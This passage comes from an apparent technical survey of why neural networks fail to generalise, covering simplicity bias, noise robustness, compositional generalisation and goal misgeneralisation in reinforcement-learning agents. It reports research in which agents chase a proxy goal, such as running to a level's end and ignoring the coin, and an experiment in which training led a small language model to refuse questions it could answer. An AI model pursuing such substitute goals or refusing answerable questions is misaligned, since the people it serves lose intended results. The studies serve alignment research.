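The classifier in the example gave colour more weight because colour was the better clue, but it still used shape to some extent. Neural networks can rely entirely on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the answer equally well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They had mostly credited it with helping networks generalise until Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) described its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

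They measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If all the positive examples lie to the right of all the negative ones, one piece is enough. In their complex features, called slabs, the two classes alternated across five or seven bands, which need four or six pieces respectively.

Even when every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest. Shuffling the simple feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label, reduced performance to chance. Shuffling the complex features in the same way made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature.

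They found the same thing with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit and were unaffected by changes to the photograph. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time without the digits. A zero joined to a truck is a new combination of familiar halves, and a network that follows the digit will put it in the car class with no loss of confidence.

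In another test, a classifier using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the seven-band features could reach 100%. Networks trained on both kinds used only the simple feature and reached about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples. The worked example can't explain this, because its classifier had the best possible weights for its training data and these networks did not.

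They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many inputs of pure noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature were larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out that the network learns the three-band feature later.

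Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, objected that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets, where features are unusually easy to define. They gave a general definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. According to the research summary in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), transformers, the networks behind language models, typically learn the effects of small groups of inputs before those of larger groups.

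Gradient starvation may be only one of the causes. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that networks with random weights already favour simple functions before training, because of the kind of units they contain. It also describes experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias, so adding layers may not reduce it.

Less artificial images provide some evidence too. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures often relied on a few low-frequency components (broad, slowly varying patterns), although the fine detail predicted the label better. It is harder to say how strong the bias is in ordinary training, because earlier ways of measuring it depended on carefully controlled datasets, as *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out.

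The amount of training data may decide when a network gives up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a model p on N examples is

cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. The reliable feature becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the reliable model took 50,000 more bits to describe and saved 0.05 bits per example, for instance, the switch would come at a million examples.

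This account explains why a shortcut with few exceptions lasts so long: each exception counts heavily against it, but there are too few to justify a more complex rule. It also implies that more data can eventually do harm, because enough examples can justify learning complicated cues that are slightly more predictive in training but useless elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on coloured digits, some with small watermarks that a network would benefit from memorising only if it had a lot of data. The networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. On this view, the networks that stayed at 95% in the experiment by Shah and colleagues might have switched with more data.

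Training can also change a network's preference for the simple feature. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used repeated rounds of a modified training method on the same images of digits and photographs, which made networks extract more information from the photographs. Related methods for making a group of models learn different features didn't help in language modelling, where the groups did about as well as models that differed only by chance.

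### Why random noise rarely points at the boundary

Noise is even less effective at changing a classifier's answer when the input is an image, because an image has many more dimensions than the two-feature example. An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and the classifier's decision boundary divides that space into regions with different answers. If the nearest point on the boundary is at distance r from the image, a change aimed straight at that point needs length r to alter the answer.

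Only a small part of a change in a random direction usually goes towards the boundary. The squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, and in a random direction they are equal on average, so each component has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. A random change therefore moves the input towards the boundary by only about 1/√d of its length, and must be about r√d long to cross it, where r is the length of the shortest change that does. A colour image 64 pixels square has 12,288 values, so a random change must typically be about 111 times as long as the shortest one.

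In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the required length grows with √d for linear classifiers. They extended the result to boundaries with small enough curvature, and their estimates closely matched measurements on the deep networks of the time. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) obtained the same scaling for other kinds of random noise, including the Gaussian noise that experimenters often add to images. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) likewise describe the boundary as far away in most random directions and very close in a few special ones.

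Strong enough static will still change the answer, even in a large image. If noise with standard deviation σ affects every number in the image, its total length is about σ√d. Only about 1/√d of that length is in the direction of the boundary, so the noise moves the image towards the boundary by about σ, regardless of d. Whether the answer changes therefore depends on how σ compares with r.

Unlike noise, a change of colour moves many pixels in the same direction. Suppose a digit covers 100 pixels and a new colour changes one number in each of them by the same amount, δ. The image moves by δ√100 = 10δ along the direction that represents colour. Independent noise with standard deviation δ in each of those pixels moves it only about δ in that direction, because most of the noise cancels out. Both change each pixel by about the same amount, but the new colour has about ten times the effect on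 a classifier that relies on colour.

In many networks, the direction in which the boundary is close seems to be the shortcut. Shah and colleagues looked for small changes that would alter a network's answer when added to almost any image. For a network trained on the digits joined to photographs, 99.3% of the best such change was in the digit. Recombination moves an image much further in the same direction.

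Fawzi and colleagues also analysed a case between random and deliberate changes. They chose m of d directions at random and looked for the worst change using only those. To alter the model's answer, that change must be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary, or only 10 times as long when 1% of the directions are available. A slightly structured disturbance can therefore do much more harm than purely random noise, so the square-root argument doesn't safely extend to everything people call noise.

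### Are simple features safer to shift?

In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) found that models withstand shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. This appears to contradict the account given so far, because if networks depend so heavily on simple features, we would expect shifts in those features to hurt performance the most.

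Their theory concerns a prediction of the form f(x) + g(y), where x is the simple feature and y the complex one. A simple relationship takes less data to learn, so the error in f tends to be small. After a shift, the error on the test data is at most roughly

2 × (ν_xy × error in f + ν_y × total training error)

where ν_xy is the largest factor by which any combination of x and y becomes more common in the test, and ν_y is the same for values of y alone. A large shift that mainly involves the simple feature multiplies only the small error in f.

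This guarantee requires the correct prediction for a given x and y to be the same in training and test. Swapping the colours in the worked example breaks that condition. A high colour value was evidence for class +1 in training but is evidence for class −1 in the test, so the correct prediction for an ambiguous shape changes. The first classifier had accurately estimated the effect of colour in the training data.

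With clean digits the condition does hold, because a clear 5 is a 5 in any colour. But if red 5s never occurred in training and now appear, the factor ν_xy is infinite and this bound guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues derive other bounds that can handle infinite ratios. Shortcuts are most dangerous when two features always agree in training, however, and the researchers acknowledge that in this case how much of the prediction belongs to each feature can't be determined from the data.

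Their experiments also involve a different kind of shift. One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images of water birds and land birds placed on water or land backgrounds. A network trained to predict the background was right on 96% of test images, and one trained to predict the type of bird was right on 88%, so they counted background as the simpler feature. They then changed the share of land backgrounds in the test set while keeping the share of water birds fixed, and vice versa. The bird classifier's accuracy varied less when the share of land backgrounds changed than when the share of water birds did.

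Such a test can miss complete dependence on the background. Suppose half the test birds are water birds and each bird gets a background at random. A classifier that used only the background would be right half the time whether 10% or 90% of the backgrounds were land, so it would appear perfectly resilient to changes in background. The test has to change which birds go with which backgrounds to expose this dependence.

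In another of their experiments, a simulated robot arm pushed an object whose mass varied more widely in testing than in training, which is closer to an unseen-value shift. The results are therefore compatible with the shortcut account. A network can learn the effect of a simple feature accurately and cope well when that feature becomes more common or more variable, but still fail badly when the feature comes to indicate a different answer.

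### The coin at the end of the level

The same fault can appear in an agent that chooses actions, where it can look like the pursuit of a different goal. CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers built to test how well agents perform on new levels. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

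In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play this game with the coin always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had seen coins and the middle of a level before, so a coin in the middle was a new combination of familiar things.

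Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. The difference is like that between a score with the wrong sign and a score with a smaller margin. Heavy static on the screen would more likely make an agent clumsy, while moving the coin left its skills intact but sent it to the wrong place. The robot arms that picked up soup when asked for butter failed in much the same way.

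An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so raw scores can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better survival could explain a difference this small, and the agent often went straight past the coin.

In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the last 20%. The training data only had to break the link between the coin and the very end of the level, not include every combination.

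The two per cent threshold does not hold for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from an easier substitute. In one world, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Agents given standard training went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the levels to have the cheese away from the dish.

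The reason is again that training optimizes average reward. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most about 1% of the available reward. Training counts as successful if the agent's average reward is within some margin of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that when the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere is smaller than this margin, an agent that pursues the substitute goal can still meet this standard. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is. The researchers had more success with methods that keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned.

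It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents to reach coloured shapes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Which feature counts as "simple" evidently depends on the particular shapes, colours and network, so a ranking from one experiment may not hold in the next.

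Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal or on two goals in succession, and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. The agents chose fairly consistently between objects they had never had to choose between before. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the choices, correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often.

The order of training also mattered. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, such as its colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the second goal's new features. Brown and Young connect this with gradient starvation, because an agent that can already find its target by colour makes few of the errors it would need to learn the shape. A shortcut learned early in training can therefore limit what an agent learns later, even when the later training data would have been enough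 for a fresh agent.

Good training results can hide a reversal even more completely when a model already contains two opposite behaviours. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that either answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected the behaviour that refused them when they were labelled B. Because the researchers built in both behaviours, the experiment shows that this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it arises in ordinary training.

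## Why do models fail on missing combinations when no feature misleads them?

There are often too many combinations to collect, as with the attributes in CelebA. With c factors of n values each, there are n^c combinations. Two factors with ten values each make 100 combinations and six make a million, although the number of separate values rises only from 20 to 60. A set of 10,000 images could show each of those 60 values 1,000 times and still cover at most 1% of the combinations.

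Very large collections also lack many combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never do. Some gaps, such as electric cheese, are unsurprising, but more plausible pairs, such as tiny seats and melted apples, were also rare or absent.

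### Grids with missing cells

To study such gaps in a controlled setting, Uselis and colleagues trained networks to name two factors of an image, such as a digit and its colour. Each factor has n values, and each value appears in training with exactly k values of the other factor, so training covers k/n of the combinations. The researchers made the test lenient, and even used its results to choose the best version of each network.

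In a grid with three values per factor and k = 2, training includes six of the nine cells. Networks were nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% for some factors, but every dataset also had a factor for which it fell by only 3% to 17%. Digit-naming accuracy fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%.

Guessing would have scored 33%, so something was still misleading the network. As with the missing blond women, the gaps in a small grid create a misleading correlation. In training, each colour never appears with one particular digit, and in the test that digit is always the correct answer for that colour.

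Larger grids come closer to a test in which no feature misleads. With ten digits and ten colours, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0% at 40% coverage and 95.1% at 80%, with 60,000 training images in both cases. These scores average the digit and the colour, so accuracy on the harder of the two was probably lower. A shortcut would help least on the grid of abstract shapes, which had 14 values per factor and k = 13, so knowing one value rules out only one of 14 possibilities for the other. A standard image network, ResNet-50, still got only 80.1% on the missing combinations, and a transformer got 66.0%.

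Raising k increases coverage and weakens the shortcut at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. Raising n while keeping k fixed is more informative. This lowers coverage and makes each value narrow down the other more sharply, for example to two options out of ten instead of two out of three. Accuracy on unseen combinations still rose on all four datasets tested this way, so having more values to tell apart evidently helps in its own right.

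A robot experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned one third of the possible commands for each vocabulary, where a command was a verb, an adjective and a noun. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it succeeded on 29%. One third of the commands was about 60 with the larger vocabulary, but only 16 with the smaller one.

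More images of the same combinations helped much less. Uselis and colleagues enlarged the training set fourfold, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. But this test used n = 3 and k = 1, so every digit had a single colour of its own. A network cannot learn from such images which label goes with the shape and which with the colour, however many there are. The researchers also tried k = 2 on photographs of real objects, and extra images again did not help. On the 14-value grid, where shortcuts were weakest, the transformer scored 66.0% originally and 57.3% in a run with twice as many images.

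Difficulty also depends on which factors are combined. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* reports that almost no architecture could handle new combinations of shape and size in any of the datasets that had both. Other pairs, such as the scale and wall colour of a simple 3D scene, can be much easier, so a coverage figure alone doesn't predict how badly a model will do.

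### Filling a missing cell by addition

An image network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer called the readout uses this list to choose an answer. A representation has linear factorisation if the list for each combination is a sum of one vector per value:

u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square)

A missing combination is then easy to work out from three others:

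u(red, square) = u(red, circle) + u(blue, square) − u(blue, circle)

The difference between a red circle and a blue circle is the effect of changing blue to red. Adding that difference to a blue square gives a red square. Suppose the network uses just two numbers, and red squares never occurred in training:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Red | (5, 0) | ? |

The missing entry is (5 + 2 − 1, 0 + 4 − 2) = (6, 2). Suppose a readout classifies colour by the score 4x − 2y, where x and y are the two numbers. Blue circles and blue squares both score 0, and red circles score 20. The red square also scores 20, so the readout classifies its colour correctly the first time it appears.

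Under this structure, Uselis and colleagues proved, two combinations per value are enough. Their training cells form a chain: colour 1 with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on, until the last colour returns to shape 1. Two colours that share a shape reveal the difference between those colours, and two shapes that share a colour reveal the difference between those shapes. By following the chain, one can work out the difference between any two values and hence every missing cell. With ten values per factor, 20 cells determine the other 80. (The published proof calls the equations for these cells independent. One is in fact redundant, but this doesn't affect the result.)

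When each value appears in only one combination, each combination gives the sum of two unknown vectors and no way to separate them. Two combinations per value can also be too few if the combinations don't connect. If red and blue occur only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with stars and hearts, every value has two partners, but nothing links the two groups, so the data don't determine what a red star looks like. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) call the missing condition connected support and prove that, for one broad class of tasks, no learner can be sure of generalising without it.

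The theorem also assumes that the network already has this representation and only has to learn the readout. It requires the vectors for different values to be independent enough that none can be replaced by a mix of the others. Sizes might fail this requirement if the vector for "medium" lay halfway between those for "small" and "large".

Ordinary training seems to produce linear factorisation only at high coverage. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases, which depend on the coverage of the training data rather than on training time. To see what information the representation contained, they fitted a new readout on examples of every combination, including those missing from the original training data.

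| Coverage | New readout | Original readout on unseen combinations | Linear factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Under 80% correct | About chance | Little or none |
| About 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Partial |
| Above about 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | Strong |

The middle row best explains why models fail without a misleading feature. The network has learned to detect red and to detect squares, and a suitable readout could identify both. But the network's representation of a red square can't be predicted from its representations of red circles and blue squares, so the original readout misclassifies it. The theorem is therefore less helpful than it first appears. Two combinations per value are enough for a network that already has additive representations, but networks trained from scratch needed most of the combinations to develop them.

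Pretrained models handle new combinations better. Uselis and colleagues used representations from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, to estimate one vector per value from just two combinations. For some factors, the best model could identify the value in new combinations more than 90% of the time. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but neither was perfect. They also trained small classifiers on the pretrained representations of the abstract shapes. As coverage rose from 25% to 93%, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 70% to 95% for DINOv2, but only from 64% to 84% for CLIP.

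### When adding gives the wrong answer

Adding can also fail because the answer depends on how two values interact. Suppose a game pays 1 for a red square or a blue circle and 0 for the other two combinations. If the red square is the missing combination, the additive rule adds the payments for a red circle and a blue square, then subtracts the payment for a blue circle. It predicts 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, but the correct payment is 1. Changing blue to red lowers the payment for circles and raises it for squares, so the effect learned from circles doesn't apply to squares.

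Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved that a whole class of models has this limitation. A kernel model keeps its internal features fixed and learns only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models under some conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. For an input with values a and b that occurred together in training, the model's output has the form

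f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term belongs to that exact pair, and it allows the model to fit any training data at all. If the pair never occurred in training, this term drops out:

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

A kernel model can therefore learn every payment in the game's training data and still has to add when it reaches the missing cell.

The same limit rules out transitive inference, such as concluding that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one hidden group, D, E and F belong to another, and two items match if they are in the same group. If A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all missing from training, a model should still score the first two high and the last two low. But an additive model can't get all four right, because its scores for A–C and D–F have the same total as its scores for A–F and D–C. Both totals contain f₁(A), f₁(D),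 f₂(C) and f₂(F).

With three or more factors the limit is looser, because the model can also use any pair of values that occurred together in training. In one task, the answer depends on one of two features, and a context value determines which one. The model only has to learn how each feature works in each context, so it can succeed even when the two features form a new pair. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' robot policy did well on new three-step tasks after training on every pair of steps.

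Lippl and Stachenfeld found that an additive formula of this kind also predicted the answers of several trained image networks well, but they tested this on tasks that such a formula can solve. Networks that change their internal features during training may be able to learn rules that kernel models can't.

### Remembering part of the answer

Models can fail on a missing combination even when adding the values of its parts would give the right answer. In another task from Lippl and Stachenfeld, the two inputs stand for whole numbers from −4 to 4 and the correct output is their sum. The training data contain every pair that includes a zero, such as 4 + 0 and 0 + 2. After training, a typical kernel model answers all of these correctly but gives 4 instead of 6 for 4 + 2.

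Training causes this by spreading the credit for each answer over all the features that were active. For 4 + 0, some of the credit goes to features that respond to the 4 and some to features that respond to that exact pair. Together they give the right total. When the model meets 4 + 2, the features for the new pair have learned nothing, so their share of the answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They proved that the model multiplies every correct sum by the same factor:

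m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values that appear with every value in training. Only zero does in this example, so p = 1. S measures how strongly the features encode single values rather than pairs, and is at most 0.5. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m = 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. Raising p to 3 gives 0.86, and 5 gives 0.91. More combinations make the leak smaller, but it disappears only if S is 0.5 and no features encode pairs.

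Each number contributes the same amount to every training answer, so no shortcut is involved here. The researchers found the same shrinkage in convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, that added pairs of handwritten digits. Their answers were too small by a roughly constant factor. The answers were closer to the truth when training included more combinations or when the two digits were further apart in the image, which made the network less likely to encode them as a unit. Other image networks showed a similar but noisier pattern. This shrinkage matters most when the output is a quantity, because in a yes-or-no task an answer can shrink by a third and still be on the correct side of the boundary.

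*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) describes a related problem in datasets where each item shares some features with others and also has a unique tag. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight items. If a model learned only from the shared features, four items chosen at random would be enough to work out those features' effects 91% of the time. But a model has to learn each tag separately.

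The study analysed linear networks with one hidden layer, where every input can affect every output. Because features and tags vary together in the training data, the network learns patterns that mix them, so the tags influence outputs that should depend only on the shared features. The study proved this for every dataset of this type. Splitting the network into modules solves the problem only if the split is perfect, because a module that receives any of the tags mixes them in again.

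A less artificial test used images of three-digit numbers. The networks had to name each digit and also pick the whole number from 1,000 labels. When one network did both jobs through the same layers, learning the whole-number labels made it worse at reading digits in the test images. A network with a separate stream for each job read the digits almost without error. But its designers had to know in advance which outputs to separate, and how a network could learn this on its own is still an open question.

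Networks can also mix useful features with ones that have no relation to the answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, traced this to units that output zero for negative inputs. During training, such a unit comes to respond mainly to one class. Each time it responds, training strengthens its connection to whatever else is in the image, including the background. Images of the other class have similar backgrounds and would cancel this effect, but the unit outputs zero for them, so they don't change its weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that the unit's weights on background features grow even when those features are independent of the label. With linear units, the effects cancel and the problem disappears.

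The unit then depends partly on the background to become active. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, each background feature lies between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the test. The changed background lowers the unit's input, sometimes below zero, where the evidence about the object is lost. By the definitions used here, this is an unseen-value shift, but the mechanism might also apply to missing combinations, which they did not test. A unit that responds to 5s would build up weight on every colour in which 5s appeared, and would respond less to a 5 in the one colour that was missing.

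Zhang and colleagues found that good representations are hard to copy. They trained new networks to reproduce the representations of pretrained models such as CLIP, using images from the usual training sets. The copies were about as accurate as the originals on familiar kinds of images. On altered versions of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the copies closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the remaining gap, because any shortcuts in the original representations should affect the original and the copy alike.

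### Does success require additive representations?

The results so far show that linear factorisation is enough for generalising to new combinations if the readout is right. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked whether a successful model must have it. They considered models with a fixed representation and a linear readout, and defined success by three conditions:

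- The readout has room for every combination, so that each one corresponds to some possible representation.
- After training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout classifies all combinations correctly.
- Readouts trained on different permitted sets give every input exactly the same probabilities.

For factors with two values, they proved that a model trained by a standard method can meet these conditions only if its representation has linear factorisation and the directions for different factors are at right angles. In the example above, changing blue to red moves the representation by (4, −2), and changing a circle to a square moves it by (1, 2). These directions are at right angles because 4 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = 0, so changing the shape does not change the colour score. If they were not at right angles, the best boundary between red and blue could depend on which shapes were in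 the training set.

The condition that probabilities be identical is very strict, because a model could name every combination correctly and still fail it by being slightly more confident after training on one set than on another. The researchers call this condition an idealisation. The permitted training sets are also quite generous. They can be either any set of just over half the combinations or a small set chosen so that each factor changes by itself. "Requires" in the paper's title therefore applies to models that meet an ideal standard, and a model that is right most of the time might work in some other way.

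Real models partly fit the prediction. The researchers examined several versions of CLIP, SigLIP (another model that matches images with text) and DINO. A sum of one vector for each factor's value explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of their representations, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained network. The cosine similarity between directions for different factors, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 for parallel directions, averaged 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one.

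Models with more additive representations were also better at new combinations. The researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on other combinations. The pattern held across three sets of images, for models trained with and without text. This correlation doesn't prove that additive structure causes the better results, since better training could have produced both.

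Redhardt and colleagues found a similar relationship in networks trained on artificial tasks. When a network could handle new combinations, a linear formula could recover the separate components of a task from its internal activity. Some networks failed even though they received these components already separated, and their deeper layers had lost the separation. The pattern was looser in four image generators, which did better on unusual prompts, such as a panda with melons for eyes, when the separate elements were easier to recover from their internal activity.

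### Does scale close the gap?

Redhardt and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence for the other side. They trained plain neural networks, with no special architecture for recombination, on tasks built from modules. Each module is a grid of numbers, and each task adds several grids together to form a small network whose outputs the model has to predict. Larger models did better on unseen combinations of modules, provided they had enough training tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, their predictions explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs with each of the six ways of describing the task to them.

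They also proved that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising the combinations would take exponentially more units. So an efficient solution exists, and the experiments suggest that training often finds it, but there is no proof that it always will.

This is compatible with the finding that more data doesn't help, because the two teams added different kinds of data. Uselis and colleagues added images of combinations that were already in the training set, while Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. When Uselis and colleagues also added new combinations, accuracy rose in their experiments too. The papers' titles make the disagreement look larger than it is, and Redhardt and colleagues softened theirs between July and October 2025, from *Scale leads to compositional generalization* to *Scaling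 can lead to compositional generalization*.

The models still differed greatly in how much coverage they needed. The image networks needed about 75% coverage for reliable results. Redhardt and colleagues left 99% or more of the tasks out of training in some experiments, and performance on those tasks still improved as the families grew.

The number of components explains part of this difference. Choosing six modules out of 25 gives 177,100 combinations. A random 1% of them is 1,771 tasks, and each pair of modules appears in about 89 of those, so the sample covers every pair. In a grid with only two factors, a missing combination is a missing pair, which is much harder for a model to handle. The image networks also had to find the factors among the pixels, whereas Redhardt and colleagues gave their models a description of each task's components.

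Performance on new combinations also depends on which combinations are in the training data. Redhardt and colleagues found that performance dropped when a few modules were rare in training or when the modules fell into disconnected groups, but not when a few modules were especially common. Doubling a dataset by collecting more of what is already common might therefore not improve performance on new combinations.

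Other work supports the distinction between more data and more varied data. *DIVE* (2026) reports that, for AI agents that use software tools, more training examples of the same kind could not make up for missing variety, and larger amounts widened the gap on most tests with unfamiliar tools. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), small language models trained on data with little variety failed badly at recalling facts from new pairings of familiar sentence patterns and word positions. Increasing the number of layers from one to ten did not solve this. However, the models with the most varied data needed longer training before the variety helped.

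Some apparent successes may also come from new combinations that are effectively the same as ones the model saw in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters. One operation sorts the letters and another moves each one forward in the alphabet. Applied to "cab", they give "bcd" in either order. A model that has learned one order can therefore often answer correctly for the other without learning to combine the two steps.

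When the researchers removed all such overlaps between training and test, accuracy fell to almost zero in models trained to give only the final answer. Their strict rule counted two sequences as equivalent if both gave the same output for as few as 1% of inputs. Transformers with 12 layers instead of three showed similar trends.

Duplicates of this kind can't explain why Redhardt and colleagues succeeded, because their setup required every combination of modules to produce a different task. How the parts combine may matter more. Their tasks add the modules together, and each module contributes in the same way whatever the others are. In a sequence of operations, by contrast, each step works on the result of the one before, so a model that gives only the final answer must carry out every step internally.

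## When is noise the harder test?

Enough noise can destroy the evidence in an image, so that even an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the image, can only guess. Recombining known features leaves that evidence intact. Whether new combinations are harder than noise therefore depends on how much noise there is.

### Accuracy at different noise levels

Suppose an image shows one of two digits that differ in 100 pixels, each black (0) in one digit and white (1) in the other. Static adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The best strategy is to choose the digit whose clean image is closer to the noisy one. The clean images are √100 = 10 apart, so this strategy fails only when the noise moves the image more than 5 units towards the wrong digit. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the strategy's accuracy is Φ(5/σ), where Φ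 is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Noise level σ | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 69.1% |
| 50 | 54.0% |

People and networks don't know the exact outline in advance, so they fail at much lower noise levels. Their accuracy still tends to fall from its in-distribution level towards chance as the noise grows. If a model's accuracy on new combinations lies between those two values, an experimenter can make either shift look worse by choosing the noise level σ. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the network read 38.7% of the recombined digits correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Static would have lowered its accuracy by more or less than recombination did, depending on how heavy the static was.

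Static is unlikely to push accuracy as close to zero as recombined flat backgrounds do, because a network that gave the same answer to every noisy image would still be right one time in nine.

Noise can be the harder test without being severe if training has already mixed the factors. In the two-feature example, doubling the spread was enough, because recombination did not hurt the classifier that ignored colour. The effect of noise also depends on the model. Blur, fog and distortion lowered one robot policy's performance by 10 percentage points and another's by about 70.

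### Failing while the evidence is still there

A model that scores at chance on noisy images may just be bad at reading them. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three image networks on twelve kinds of altered image. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They were more accurate than the networks on nearly every kind. The margin was small for low contrast and larger for blur and uniform noise, which adds a random amount within a fixed range to each pixel.

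*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that at one level of uniform noise, people were still right 50% to 60% of the time while every network was at about chance (6.25%), so the images must still have contained useful evidence. One of the networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong uniform noise. With equal numbers of images in each of the 16 categories, giving the same answer almost every time still scores about chance.

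Image models have largely caught up with people since then. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, again with 16 categories. The best model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores. People still did slightly better on two of the distortions.

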